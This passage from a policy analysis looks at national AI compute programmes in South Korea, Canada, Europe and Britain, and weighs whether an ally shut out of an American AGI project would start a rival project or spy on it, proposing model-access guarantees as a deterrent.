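| South Korea | A competition to build national models, and other AI work | About 10 trillion won for all AI work in 2026 | Nvidia has promised over 260,000 chips to the government and companies |
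| Canada | Sovereign compute strategy | C$2 billion over five years | New public and private data centres |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 250 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 4, a leading American model of July 2025. If EFAI's chips were equally fast, it would need its whole allocation for two and a half years to match that. A British start-up's 1 million GPU-hours would cover 0.4 per cent of the Grok 4 total.

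France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a laboratory for frontier models. Its stated interests include models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods. The founders favour open science but haven't said whether they will publish model weights. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reported that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. That is €160 million a year. AMD, an American chipmaker, is a founding partner, so the laboratory won't be free of American suppliers.

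The laboratory's launch partly reversed the autumn's doubts about developing frontier technology in Europe. In mid-September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that Europe could get the most out of frontier technology without developing it, according to the Armenian site mitk.am (2026). Mistral, the French company that is Europe's leading developer, called giving up on frontier development a strategic mistake. By December von der Leyen was citing American and Chinese restrictions on technology as a reason to invest where Europe was most dependent, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. On the same day Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, promised to build computing capacity together.

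European leaders also have larger plans, but much of the money isn't available yet. WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) describes a fund that would buy stakes in AI and other technology companies. The fund has no fixed budget, and the Commission wants it to begin in 2028, according to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum*. The EU has also invited bids to build seven AI "gigafactories", according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In November, 59 European founders and scientists complained that the EU had committed tens of billions of euros to these data centres while American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in a single year. They wrote that Europe couldn't win with "featherweight budgets", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge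 EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

The best-known British model project is Lumen Sovereign, which the London company Cosine is developing for defence, banks and other users that can't send their data abroad. Cosine calls it a frontier model and aims to have it ready by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). The company plans to train it on Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer backed by £225 million of government investment, as Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reported. A machine of that size could train a useful specialised model, but it would take many years to match the computing used to train a leading American model.

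The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* gives the allowance for each start-up. British executives, including Cosine's, have asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. That is 40 times the present fund. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier.

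The argument that allies lack chips is weakest for South Korea. If it used all 260,000 chips it has been promised to train one model, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about 40 days. In practice, Nvidia will deliver the chips over several years, and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai want most of them for their own factories and products. But a government that felt threatened could redirect some of them, and Korean companies also make much of the memory that AI chips need.

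Most of these programmes began before the June directive. Canada announced its strategy in 2024, South Korea chose its first teams in 2025, and Cosine announced its coalition four days before the directive. The directive may have strengthened the case for these programmes, but it can't have caused them. They are therefore weak evidence that excluding an ally makes it build its own system, and better evidence that allies already wanted some independence.

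For most allies, then, 30 per cent looks high as the chance of starting, within three years, an AGI project worth stealing from. The figure is more believable for South Korea, or for several European countries working together. It should rise if training becomes much cheaper, or if the ally can build on a Chinese open model.

### Reducing the motive to build

Promising the ally use of the finished model would weaken its motive to spy and might also discourage a rival project, without admitting anyone. In the example, suppose this promise cut the chance of a rival project from 30 to 10 per cent. The total risk under exclusion would then fall from 55 to 48 per cent. This is the same as the risk with the ally inside at the ordinary leak rate, but no allied engineer would have learned a training method.

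The ally is more likely to believe the promise if the promise limits when Washington can suspend access, as the export agreement should. The promise should also give the ally priority use of enough computing power to run the model. It could let the ally keep an older model on its own computers, so that the ally would lose less in a dispute. That copy could be stolen, so the project should choose a model whose theft would no longer do much harm.

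Britain got something like this after 1958. It kept its own warheads but bought American Polaris missiles to carry them, and its programme became closely tied to the American one. It gave up some independence for a system it couldn't easily have afforded alone. A modern ally might accept a similar trade if it trusted Washington to keep supplying the model.

American officials could look for signs that an excluded ally was moving towards a serious AGI project of its own. The ally might reserve most of its national computing power for one unnamed customer, recruit its citizens back from American laboratories, or stop publishing research in a field where its scientists had been active. For an ally inside the American project, the worrying sign would be a new institute at home that hired people as soon as they finished their time in America. Washington would do better to ask the ally about such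 an institute early than to expel its remaining staff, because expulsion would send all the experienced staff home at once.
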